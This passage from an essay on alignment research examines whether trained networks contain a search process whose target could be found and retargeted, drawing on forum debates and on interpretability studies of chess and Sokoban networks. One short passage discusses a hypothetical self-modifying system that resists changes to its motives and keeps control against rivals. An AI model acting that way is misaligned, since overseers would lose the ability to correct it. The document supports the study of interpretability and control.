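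Wentworth replied that a system can generate new heuristics by problem relaxation, and that heuristics mostly depend on the environment anyway. Wentworth developed the second point in the post about Benito. All problems in an environment share its constraints, such as the laws of physics, human laws, and limits on time and money, and the same few constraints tend to be the bottleneck for many different goals. For example, a very busy person can start planning a meeting, a vacation or a trip to the movies by finding a free slot. Someone with plenty of free time would gain little from doing this.

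Wentworth also appeals to "natural abstraction", the idea that distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the rest. If so, very different goals may depend on the same few quantities, and a system could reuse what it has learned about influencing them. A system can also cache solutions to recurring subproblems. Wentworth doesn't count caching as a heuristic, because it mostly speeds up a search without steering it, but it too can help with many goals.

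The small grid has simple versions of all of these. The wall's only gap is at (2,4), so reaching the gap is a useful subgoal for every trip across. A system could store the route from the start to the gap and reuse it to reach any of the ten squares on the far side. For such a trip, all that matters about a square's position is its distance from the gap, so one number can replace two coordinates.

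### Distances from a landmark

Andrew Goldberg and Chris Harrelson (2005), in *Computing the Shortest Path*, developed a kind of heuristic that makes Wentworth's claim easy to test. The method is to pick a point L as a landmark and compute the distance d(L, x) from it to every other point x in advance. For any target t, the heuristic at a point n is then

h(n) = |d(L, t) − d(L, n)|

This estimate is never too high on a map where every road runs both ways. If t is 12 steps from the landmark and n is 5 steps from it, then n must be at least 7 steps from t, because otherwise the route from the landmark to t through n would take fewer than 12 steps.

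With the landmark at (0,0), the table for the grid is:

```
row 4    4   5   6   7   8
row 3    3   4   #   8   9
row 2    2   3   #   9  10
row 1    1   2   #  10  11
row 0    0   1   #  11  12
col      0   1   2   3   4
```

For the target (4,0), the landmark table gives an estimate of |12 − 0| = 12 at the start, which is correct, whereas the estimate that ignored the walls was 4. Using the table, and again breaking ties in favor of the lower h, A* explores only the 12 squares on its route before it reaches the target.

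The table also works for trips that don't start at the landmark. From (1,2) to (4,1), it gives |11 − 3| = 8, which is correct, and it is also correct for every other trip from one side of the wall to the other. It does worse on trips that stay on one side. For example, (0,4) and (1,3) are two steps apart, but both are four steps from the landmark, so the table's estimate is 0. The estimate that ignores walls is exact there, because no wall is in the way. If the program takes the larger of the two estimates, it gets the exact distance for all 420 pairs of squares. Adding 21 stored numbers, none of them chosen with a target in mind, therefore gives the program a perfect heuristic for every target on this grid.

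Now suppose a system only ever had to reach (4,4), and learned a table of distances from each square to that target. If the target moves to (4,0) and the system keeps using the old table, the search goes to the old target first and explores 19 of the 21 open squares. The search is also no longer guaranteed to find the shortest route, because the old table can overestimate the distance to the new target. At (4,1), one step from the new target, the table still lists the distance as 3.

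The system could make better use of the old table by treating the old target, (4,4), as a landmark. The old target is 4 steps from the new one and 8 from the start, so the estimate at the start is |4 − 8| = 4. That estimate is valid, but no better than one that ignores the walls.

| Heuristic for the target (4,0) | Estimate at the start | Squares explored |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from the landmark (0,0) | 12 | 12 |
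| Walls ignored | 4 | 15 |
| Old target (4,4) used as a landmark | 4 | 16 |
| Distances to the old target, unchanged | 8 | 19 |

The two tables have the same number of entries and describe the same walls, so the old table is just as much about the environment as the landmark table. The old table does badly because it measures distances from a point that happens to be unhelpful for the new trip. The gap would be an even worse landmark for this trip, because it is six steps from both the start and the target, so the estimate at the start would be 0.

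Wentworth is therefore right that good heuristics can be independent of the goal, but training won't necessarily find them. For a system that only ever has to reach (4,4), the old table is perfect and requires no subtraction. In a larger and more irregular maze, it would still be perfect for that target, while a single landmark would often give estimates much too low. Training would favor the landmark table only if the system had to reach many different squares, either as goals or as subgoals along the way.

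### Which changes of goal a heuristic survives

The constraints behind a heuristic have to stay the same. If someone removes the wall at (2,0), the true distance from (0,0) to (4,0) falls to 4, but the landmark table still gives 12. Changes that only make trips longer do less harm. If rubble makes some squares slower to cross, the estimates become less accurate but can't become too high.

For a shortcut to stay useful, the new goal also has to be of the same kind as the old one. Wentworth's route-finding examples all change the destination but keep the task of finding a short route. Suppose the new goal on the grid were to visit as many squares as possible without entering any square twice. The walls would matter just as much, but a table of shortest distances would hardly help. Xu's pawn example also changes the kind of goal, since it changes what counts as success in chess but keeps the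 rules the same. A fair test of the hypothesis would include such changes as well as new destinations.

Heuristics for the early part of a plan probably transfer better than heuristics for the end. On the grid, a trip from the start to any square beyond the wall begins with the same six steps to the gap, and only the remaining one to six steps depend on the target. In chess, active and well-protected pieces are useful for many purposes, while an endgame table is useful for only one. A person who knows how to raise money and hire people can open a hospital or a casino, but will need very different expertise to run them. A system might therefore pursue a new goal competently for quite a while before the loss of its old heuristics became obvious.

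Learned value functions can be reused in the same limited way. The animal at the fork could switch between food and water because it had learned to predict both. If Stockfish had learned to predict how many pawns each side would have at move 40, retargeting it to pawns would be much easier. Its training didn't reward this prediction, because in normal chess the number of pawns matters only through its effect on the result.

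### Whether a retargeted system could compete

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, asked Xu whether the argument depended on trained systems being the best possible optimizers for their objectives. Xu said no, because most tasks have heuristics that are much faster than fully general methods, and this is enough to put fairly strong pressure on training to specialize. Xu also expected heuristics to multiply a system's speed rather than add a fixed amount, so that general methods "just can't compete".

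Options multiply with each step of a plan, so heuristics that narrow them less at each step can make the search much slower. If a plan has ten steps with ten options at each, heuristics that narrow the options to three per step leave about 59,000 plans. If they narrow the options only to five per step after the goal changes, about 9.8 million plans remain. The heuristics still rule out more than 99.9% of all plans, but the search takes about 165 times as long as it did for the old goal.

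Xu's own example is sorting. Shuffling ten cards until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort, a standard sorting method, needs only about 24 comparisons. This shows how much a method can gain from the structure of a problem. But quicksort takes the ordering rule as an input, so the same code can sort names alphabetically or by length. It is specialized to sorting but not to a particular order, so the example fits Wentworth's view of heuristics at least as well as Xu's.

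One participant accepted that most tasks favor specialization, but replied that specialized systems won't be AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which could do most kinds of intellectual work), and that AGIs will pose most of the risk to humanity's survival. Kokotajlo, who credited Wentworth with a similar point, argued that large networks trained on diverse data find general techniques. A system that generalizes well enough to count as an AGI should then be general enough to retarget to many tasks outside its training.

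Xu answered that a general agent can still be far better at some goals than at others. People are general, yet they seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and find it much easier to pursue status than to construct large cubes of iron. They also build tools to get around their weaknesses. Xu expects general AI systems to do the same, so a system that manufactures semiconductors would train specialized predictors in addition to thinking harder, which it could do because success at making chips is measurable. A system retargeted to human values would have no comparable way to build tools for its new goal, because nobody knows how to measure success at it. Having a concept of human values would not be enough, since the system would also have to estimate how each action affects them in the long run.

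Slow feedback is a more serious problem for Wentworth's proposal than the loss of an evaluation function in chess. A chess engine with a new goal can play millions of games against itself and measure how well each one meets the goal. Even a system that is very good at inventing heuristics needs some way to tell which of them work, and if its goal is to make a town a better place to live thirty years from now, the results come far too late. Such a system would probably still have useful heuristics for raising money and getting planning permission, but little idea which buildings to put up.

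Kokotajlo said that he had never assumed a general system would be equally good at everything. He took Xu to be worried that retargeted systems would lose out to unmodified ones, but he expected less competition than that. If interpretability tools were good enough to retarget one system, he thought, people could probably retarget all the relevant ones, which would then serve human values "inefficiently but well enough to save the day". Xu thought competitiveness would matter a lot even under moderate pressure. He imagined a gap much larger than a factor of ten, more like having only support vector machines (an older machine-learning method) when everyone else has gradient descent.

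Neither had measurements of how much competence a capable system would lose, and a factor of ten could be tolerable for one task and disastrous for another. Evan R. Murphy, another commenter, thought Xu's argument against retargeting a finished system was good, but pointed out that finding the search and reading its target could still be valuable. Developers who found the wrong target could retrain the system with the right one, perhaps without repeating all of the training, and the system would then learn heuristics suited to that target.

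## Learned responses in place of search

If a shortcut becomes good enough, it can replace the search it once sped up. Someone who has driven to the same office for ten years no longer plans the route, and may drive there by mistake when going to the dentist. A trained network might rely on learned responses like this all the time. It would then have no search process to retarget, and the first of the hypothesis's four claims would be false.

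### Solving each case or learning from solved cases

Beren Millidge calls the two ways of getting an answer direct and amortized optimization in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), borrowing the terms from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimizer works out a good answer to the case in front of it. If L(x, y) measures how bad answer y is for case x, it computes

y*(x) = the y that minimizes L(x, y)

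and starts again for every new x. An amortized optimizer does most of its work in advance. It takes N cases with known good answers, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and fits a single function f with adjustable parameters φ to all of them:

φ* = the φ that minimizes (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; φ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the function's answer is from the known one. For a new case, the system just computes f(x; φ*). Fitting the function may take a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use.

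For example, a direct method can find a square root by starting with the range from 0 to 100, squaring the midpoint, discarding the half that can't contain the answer, and repeating. Ten rounds narrow the range to less than 0.1. An amortized method could fit a straight line to four solved cases, the roots of 1, 4, 9 and 16. The best-fitting line is y = 1.05 + 0.194x, so each estimate takes one multiplication and one addition. The line gives about 3.0 for the root of 10, close to the correct 3.16. But for the root of 100, which is far outside the solved cases, it gives about 20, twice the correct answer.

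If we want cube roots instead, we only have to change the direct method to cube the midpoint rather than square it. The line won't work until someone collects solved examples of cube roots and fits it again.

A commenter on Millidge's essay gave an example from language models. Engineers often train a separate network, a reward model, to score a language model's answers. They can optimize directly, by having the language model write many answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score, or they can amortize the optimization, by training the language model until its first answer usually scores well. If they replaced the reward model, the first method would follow the new scores immediately, although it could only choose among answers the language model tends to write. With the second method, the language model would need more training.

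Reinforcement learning usually provides no list of solved cases, so an amortized system has to estimate good answers from the rewards it receives. Millidge counts agents that learn a policy or a value function as amortized, and agents that plan as direct. In his account, an amortized agent repeats and generalizes behavior that led to reward in training, rather than aiming for reward when it acts, so it may contain no target to change.

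With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best answer, while an amortized one finds the answer made most likely by the solved cases it learned from. Millidge's example is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. Its training data contains people's guesses about the future but no such textbook, so better training makes it better at producing such guesses.

However, a network whose training was amortized, using cases already solved, might still search for answers to new ones. Working out the answers may be the best way to match the known ones, so training could build a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge thinks a powerful direct optimizer would be hard to fit into a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and no loops. A commenter thought this was overconfident, since nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs.

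### What it costs to serve any goal

Amortized systems are common because they take little compute to run. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge describes a trade-off curve with complete separation of goal, planner and world model at one end and specialists that do one thing well at the other. Real systems fall somewhere between, depending on what limits them most.

The 100×100 maze with 2,000 squares walled off shows what the trade-off can look like:

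| Method | Memory (bits) | Work to choose a move | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves towards one target | 16,000 | One lookup | One |
| Table of moves for every pair of squares | 128 million | One lookup | Any open square |
| A* with a map | 14,000 | Exploring up to 8,000 squares | Any open square |

The specialist's table needs an entry of two bits for each of about 8,000 squares. A* needs slightly less memory than that and serves every target, so generality requires no extra storage in this maze, but it does require more time. The full table avoids the extra time but takes about 8,000 times as much memory as the specialist's table. A system can therefore gain flexibility by using more memory or more time, and a network has a limited amount of both.

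Millidge thinks the shape of this curve could affect what kind of AI systems people build. If generality requires few resources at the relevant level of ability, a few very general systems might handle most tasks. If it requires many, there might be a huge number of specialists instead. He doesn't estimate the curve, so his argument gives a reason to doubt complete separation but can't be used to predict how much separation to expect. One commenter suggested that large language models are at an intermediate point. On this view, they can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have, because people with such goals wrote their training data, but may do much worse with stranger ones.

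### Search on a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov's objection is about how long search takes to run. Programmers usually value their own time more than the computer's, so they look for short programs that solve the problem exactly. Search often provides one, though it may be very slow.

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters to get the best results possible within the network's fixed size and number of steps. A shorter program has little advantage if it gives worse answers, and any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for a better policy.

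Searching ahead in chess quickly uses up a network's limited computation. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead (two moves by each side) leads to 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. Vendrov's hypothetical network has 50 steps of 100 million operations each, or 5 billion in total. If it evaluated all those positions, it could use only about 3,300 operations on each, whereas without searching it could use all 5 billion on the current position.

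Memory is an even tighter limit. At 32 bytes each, 1.5 million positions take 48 megabytes, but Vendrov's network has only 100 kilobytes. It would have to process the positions in small batches, which takes more steps. Search is then worthwhile only if the network gains more from looking briefly at many later positions than from studying one position more deeply.

Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as mazes whose walls change at random every time. A network can't learn where the walls will be, so it has no good shortcuts to give up for search. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, he also allows that future training methods might favor compact networks more strongly, for instance if many computers trained a network together over slow connections.

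Wentworth replied in the comments there that enumerating actions and evaluating their consequences is only "brute force search". Gradient descent is also a search method by his definition, but almost all of its work is calculating which direction to move in rather than trying out candidates.

Chess programs have long used alpha-beta pruning, which supports his point. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. If it always examines the best moves first, it can get the same result from 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449 final positions instead of 1.5 million. With the same 5 billion operations, it could use about 2 million on each position.

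But pruning works sequentially, because the program can skip a reply only after it has examined another one. Vendrov's network has just 50 sequential steps, though each can perform a vast number of operations in parallel. Efficient search therefore uses up the steps that such a network has few of. Wentworth shows that search can take less computation than enumeration, but not that efficient search would fit into a forward pass.

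Vendrov agreed that networks might learn many heuristics plus a small amount of search that uses them. He also noted that the distinction between heuristics and search disappears at the limit, because an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad action and so would be the same as a perfect policy. How the system reached its actions would still matter for retargeting, though, because a policy can be perfect for one goal and useless for another.

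### Chess and Go without search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a program can play chess using learned responses alone. They took positions from 10 million games played online and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting set of about 15 billion scored moves. To play, the network predicts a score for every legal move in the current position, and the program makes the move with the highest score, without searching through the moves that could follow.

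In fast games against people, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other chess programs, its rating was only 2299. It had some weaknesses that a little lookahead or memory would fix. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat a position and allow a draw. It also played aimlessly in won games, where many moves had almost the same score, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish help it finish some of them.

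In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers changed how a transformer represents the board and reported matching earlier grandmaster-level transformers with 30 times less computation. Vendrov's argument would lead us to expect this kind of improvement, since a better policy made better use of the available computation without any search around it.

However, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from scores that Stockfish produced by search. At 50 milliseconds per move, the scoring would take a single processor about 24 years. The scores also all measured progress toward winning, so training a network to keep its pawns instead would require a new set.

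AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, gives a more direct comparison because researchers tested the same network with and without search. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move the network rated most likely. The lower rating was still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion, so the learned responses alone were very strong. But on this scale, a player rated 2,130 points lower has about one chance in 200,000 of winning a game.

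Learned responses can therefore produce excellent play, and explicit search can still improve it enormously. Neither result shows what happens inside the network. "Without search" means only that no program outside the network looks ahead, and researchers have since found signs of look-ahead within a single forward pass of a strong chess network.

### Habits and plans in animals and people

Psychologists have studied a similar distinction in animals by changing what a reward is worth. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered food, so they couldn't learn from new results. The rats pressed less if the food they had worked for had made them ill than if the free food had. They had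 evidently remembered which food the lever produced and combined this with their new dislike of it.

Adams reported in 1982 that after long training, a change in the value of the outcome no longer changed rats' behavior. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food.

The less practiced rats didn't necessarily plan. The animal at the fork could switch between food and water using stored predictions, and a rat that had stored "lever leads to this food" could do the same. But the well-practiced rats are a clear example of a goal that became harder to change as the behavior became routine. The effect is less reliable in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it through extended training.

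Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) used a different test on people, the two-step task. A participant chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to room X 70% of the time and to room Y otherwise, while option B has the opposite odds. Each room offers a second choice that may pay money, and the chances of winning change slowly.

Suppose someone picks A, happens to end up in Y, and wins. Someone who repeats whatever paid off will pick A again, while someone who plans will pick B, because it is more likely to lead back to Y. Participants did some of both. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect was weaker after an unusual transition, such as the one from A to Y. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that people who received more detailed instructions planned most of the time, so some of the apparent habit in such experiments may have come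 from misunderstanding the task.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, the 2017 study that found people better at adjusting to new rewards than to new connections, can also distinguish stored predictions from planning. Participants first learned two chains of states, 1→3→5 and 2→4→6, where state 5 paid more than state 6. They then started from the middle states and learned about a change. In one condition, the payments in 5 and 6 swapped. In another, 3 now led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Finally, they chose between 1 and 2 without having returned to either. In both conditions 2 had become the better choice, but different strategies discover this in different cases:

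| Strategy | After new rewards | After new connections |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value for each starting state | Chooses 1 | Chooses 1 |
| Stored prediction of where each start leads | Chooses 2 | Chooses 1 |
| Planning with a map of single steps | Chooses 2 | Chooses 2 |

People's better performance after new rewards is consistent with their using both stored predictions and planning. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge interprets the wider research as showing that people rely almost entirely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they have too much else to think about, and that they plan when a task is new and difficult and they have the energy.

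Rohin Shah and Wentworth disagreed about whether someone could retarget an adult human. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah connected his doubts to his general expectation that systems adapt closely to the domains they learned in. Wentworth thought retargeting would basically work, and added that most people, if pressed, aren't sure what to point their search at.

Suppose an experienced nurse's planning now had a single target, becoming a great violinist. She could probably work out how to find a teacher and pay for lessons, as Wentworth would expect. But she might still drive to the hospital in the morning, and if someone collapsed beside her, she might start first aid before thinking about the violin. Experiments on habit suggest that changing the target of her search would change some of her behavior but not all of it. Those experiments change what an outcome is worth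 or how to reach it. None has replaced a person's outermost target, so they can't show how much of her behavior would change.

Vendrov also questioned how much search explains human success. He thinks people outdo other species mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge across generations. Another commenter replied that people invented steam engines without generations of trial and error by natural selection, and that a collection of fixed heuristics couldn't have done this. Both could be true, because people can learn most of what they do from their culture and still rely on search for the few steps that nobody has taken before.

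### Training a whole system at once

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use Millidge's argument about how much computation search takes to support their claim that training a network as a whole makes a separate goal slot unlikely. Wentworth replied that evolution also shaped whole organisms and still produced modular ones. His reply identifies a gap in their argument: engineers get better results by training everything together, but this doesn't show what structure the trained system will have. Belrose answered that she had looked into modularity and found the concept too vague to be useful. Wentworth agreed that nobody had a good formal definition, but didn't think this made the concept confused.

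Another commenter argued that training a whole network could help it plan. For instance, if several candidate plans have steps in common, the network could learn to reuse its predictions about those steps. Engineers who built the planner from fixed modules would have to think of this themselves and connect the modules to allow it. But this reuse might also make the planner harder to separate from its goal, since the network would learn to reuse whatever helps with the goals it trains on.

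The comparison with biology is therefore a good reply to the claim that training a system as a whole prevents modularity, but it gives much less reason to expect the goal to be one of the modules. A heart has a distinct job in every animal that has one, whereas a separate goal is useful mainly to a system that has to change goals.

A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, makes a different argument, that some goals would put a very capable system that can modify itself at a disadvantage. It accepts that such systems needn't share human morality and that one devoted to making paperclips is possible. But the paperclip system would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed completely. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and compete with systems that directly value becoming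 more intelligent. The essay concludes that competition would favor those other systems.

The usual answer is that a paperclip maximizer can pursue knowledge and power as steps towards paperclips, with almost no disadvantage. The essay replies that even a small disadvantage matters under enough competition. But the effect may take a very long time to appear. If one system grows by 10% a year and another by 9.9%, the faster one gains less than 10% on the other in a century. If the slower one starts out twice as large, it stays ahead for about 760 years and may be able to stop its rival before then. The essay calls this possibility "the real crux" and answers that even a system with no rivals left would need a lot of intelligence to keep control.

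A commenter also questioned whether competition favors intelligence so consistently, since ants do extremely well with very little of it. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future.

The essay's most relevant claim for the hypothesis is that a goal isn't "an inert string sitting in a locked vault outside cognition". As a system's concepts change, the meaning of its goal has to change too. This is a good reason to doubt that a goal slot could stay completely isolated from the rest of a learning system. But the essay's argument about competition concerns which goals survive, and a system could keep "become more intelligent" in a slot as easily as "make paperclips".

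### Systems that do both

Many of the strongest planning programs combine learned responses with search. Millidge describes two common ways to do it. A learned policy can provide a starting point for the search, and a learned value function can let the search stop early, as Stockfish's evaluation function does.

AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero uses both. Leaving out an adjustable constant, it decides which move to examine next by picking the highest value of

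Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability the learned policy assigns to the move, and Q is the average value of the positions the search has found after that move. N is the number of times the search has examined any move from this position, and n is the number of times it has examined this move.

Suppose N is 100. The policy strongly favors one move, with P = 0.6, and the search has examined it 80 times and found an average value of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. Another move has P = 0.05 but an average value of 0.55 after 4 examinations. Its score is 0.55 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.65, so the search examines it next. The policy determined where most of the effort went at first, but the results of the search then began to outweigh it.

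Search can improve the learned responses in turn. During training, AlphaZero adjusts its policy to match the moves its search selects. The policy learns to immediately suggest moves that previously took a search to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Similarly, a person may work something out carefully the first few times and later do it without thinking.

AlphaZero combines its policy and search in the same way on every move, whereas people seem to shift between habit and planning as the situation requires. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mainly on learned responses, because they take much less computation than search, but he says he is highly uncertain. In reply to a comment, he wrote that he knew of no good model of how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between search and learned responses.

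What retargeting could achieve in a hybrid also depends on which part controls the system. One commenter imagined a planner that gets a few broad strategies from a language model, chooses the best by an explicit objective, and then plans the details of each step in the same way. Changing that objective would redirect the system at every level, within the limits of what the language model suggests. The commenter thought AI companies were more likely to have the language model control the system and call other programs when needed. Changing a search program's target would then affect only one call, and the language model could restore the old target on the next.

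A hybrid of search and learned responses would probably be easiest to retarget in unfamiliar situations, where it has to search. In familiar ones, it would tend to keep doing what worked for its old goal, and it would gain another learned response for each problem it solved often enough. Someone who tested a new target only on unusual problems could therefore conclude that the change had worked, even though the system's everyday behavior had stayed much the same.

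## Evidence of search and changeable targets inside trained networks

Several groups of researchers have opened up trained networks to look for search and for targets that they could change. Three questions help to compare their results:

- Does the network represent future steps and use them to choose its next one?
- Does the same machinery work towards different targets?
- If someone edits the network's representation of its target, does the network pursue the new target competently?

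A network that passed all three tests would be evidence for the hypothesis's claims about search, sharing and separability. But the network might still have no lasting final goal, or have one stored outside the part that was edited.

Most of the studies combine probing with activation patching. Probes read a piece of information, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. In activation patching, researchers replace part of that activity with the corresponding part from a run on a slightly different input, and measure how much the output changes. A network may not use the information a probe finds, so studies that change the activity provide stronger evidence than those that only read it.

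### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that picks a move in a single forward pass. It has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the numbers for one square at a time.

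The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have one winning move and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because a network is most likely to need look-ahead where simple rules fail. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 with the third move in the sequence. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity for the h4 square should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

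To test this, Jenner and colleagues made small changes to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept the changes that had a large effect on Leela but little on the weaker network. They then patched activity from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, patching the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

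They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information between positions. One head in Leela often copies from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set that single connection to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads copy information along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and seem to compute what a piece could do from the square it will reach. A probe could predict the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

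This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, at least in hard puzzles. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would require before calling it search.

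*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined Leela on 609 puzzles in which it was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Patching the activations at the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. The network therefore has information about both lines that affects its choice between them.

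Cruz also found that the fifth move had a clear effect in many types of puzzle, while the seventh had a barely detectable one. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also does so from later moves, which suggests that the network reuses some machinery at different depths. The reuse is limited, though, because that head matters most in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head is more active in other positions. Cruz could not rule out that all of this is sophisticated pattern matching.

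Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela solved at some intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. About 87% of these involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

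The look-ahead still worked in the puzzles that Leela got wrong. Patching, probing and cutting the connection between the third and first moves gave much the same pattern as in puzzles that Leela solves, though patching and cutting had somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the position after the correct move as better. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the result. They shifted the activity in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

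A preference for safety makes sense in most games, and training could have produced it without any error in the training objective. Sandmann and colleagues tested the 8,648 puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and the search put 93% of its weight on the correct move. The network had applied a preference learned in ordinary positions to unusual ones.

This matters for retargeting because the look-ahead doesn't fully control the output. If someone pointed it at a new goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible, the later layers might still favor moves that are safe in normal chess. None of these three studies tested such a change. All the machinery they found works towards winning, so they support internal look-ahead but provide little evidence about whether its target is separable.

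### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play the game by reinforcement learning. They gave it no world model or planning algorithm, but they made it recurrent, so that it runs through its three layers three times before every move. It rivaled systems with built-in planning, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues concluded from its behavior alone that it was planning.

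Later researchers trained networks of the same design and studied their internal activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on the network's activity at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next enter that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

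The arrows appear gradually, forming several routes at a time that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels a short route appears first, turns out to be blocked, and is replaced by a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps before moving, the arrows became steadily better predictions of its later moves.

They then tried to change the network's plan. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They added the pattern that their probes associated with "never" to the network's activity on the short route, and added the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

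| Route changed | Success with learned patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own route | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56–81%, depending on the layer | 4–32% |

In the successful cases, the network worked out the rest of the long route without further directions. Changing a record of decisions made elsewhere would not have this effect, so the representation is part of a working planner. However, the experiment changed the route to the target but not the target itself.

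Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran harder tests on standard levels and got more mixed results. They could read the directions of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's direction worked in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have left the box stuck, so they also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5% of the time.

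Another of their probes, which comes closer to reading a goal slot, predicted with moderate accuracy which target square the network would fill next. When they edited the activity to change this prediction, the network's behavior changed accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% if any alternative target counted. The network may have no separate record of its next target, in which case the probe was picking up a side effect of the routes. Alternatively, the edit may have been too small, leaving activity for the rest of the board that still reflected the old plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this second explanation for some of their failures.

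#### What the extra time does

Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why waiting helps. Six extra steps at the start of a level raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, though the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. In levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network had otherwise been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes. With more time, it completed more of the plan before making a push it couldn't undo.

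The network also learned to create this time without being given it. It sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Giving the network six waiting steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, standing still replaced many of the circles. These results are hard to explain if the network only recalls stored responses, since a delay would not improve a stored response.

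#### The mechanism

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and three co-authors traced how the network builds its routes. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's memory hold the plan. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right.

The network's weights extend these routes in both directions. Here is a simplified version for a box at square 1 and a target at square 7, where each arrow is a high number in the "right" channel:

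```
square     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
           B                 T
start      →              →
round 1    →  →        →  →
round 2    →  →  →  →  →  →
```

The two halves meet after two rounds, while a route that grew only from the box would need five. Similar weights turn a route when it can't continue straight.

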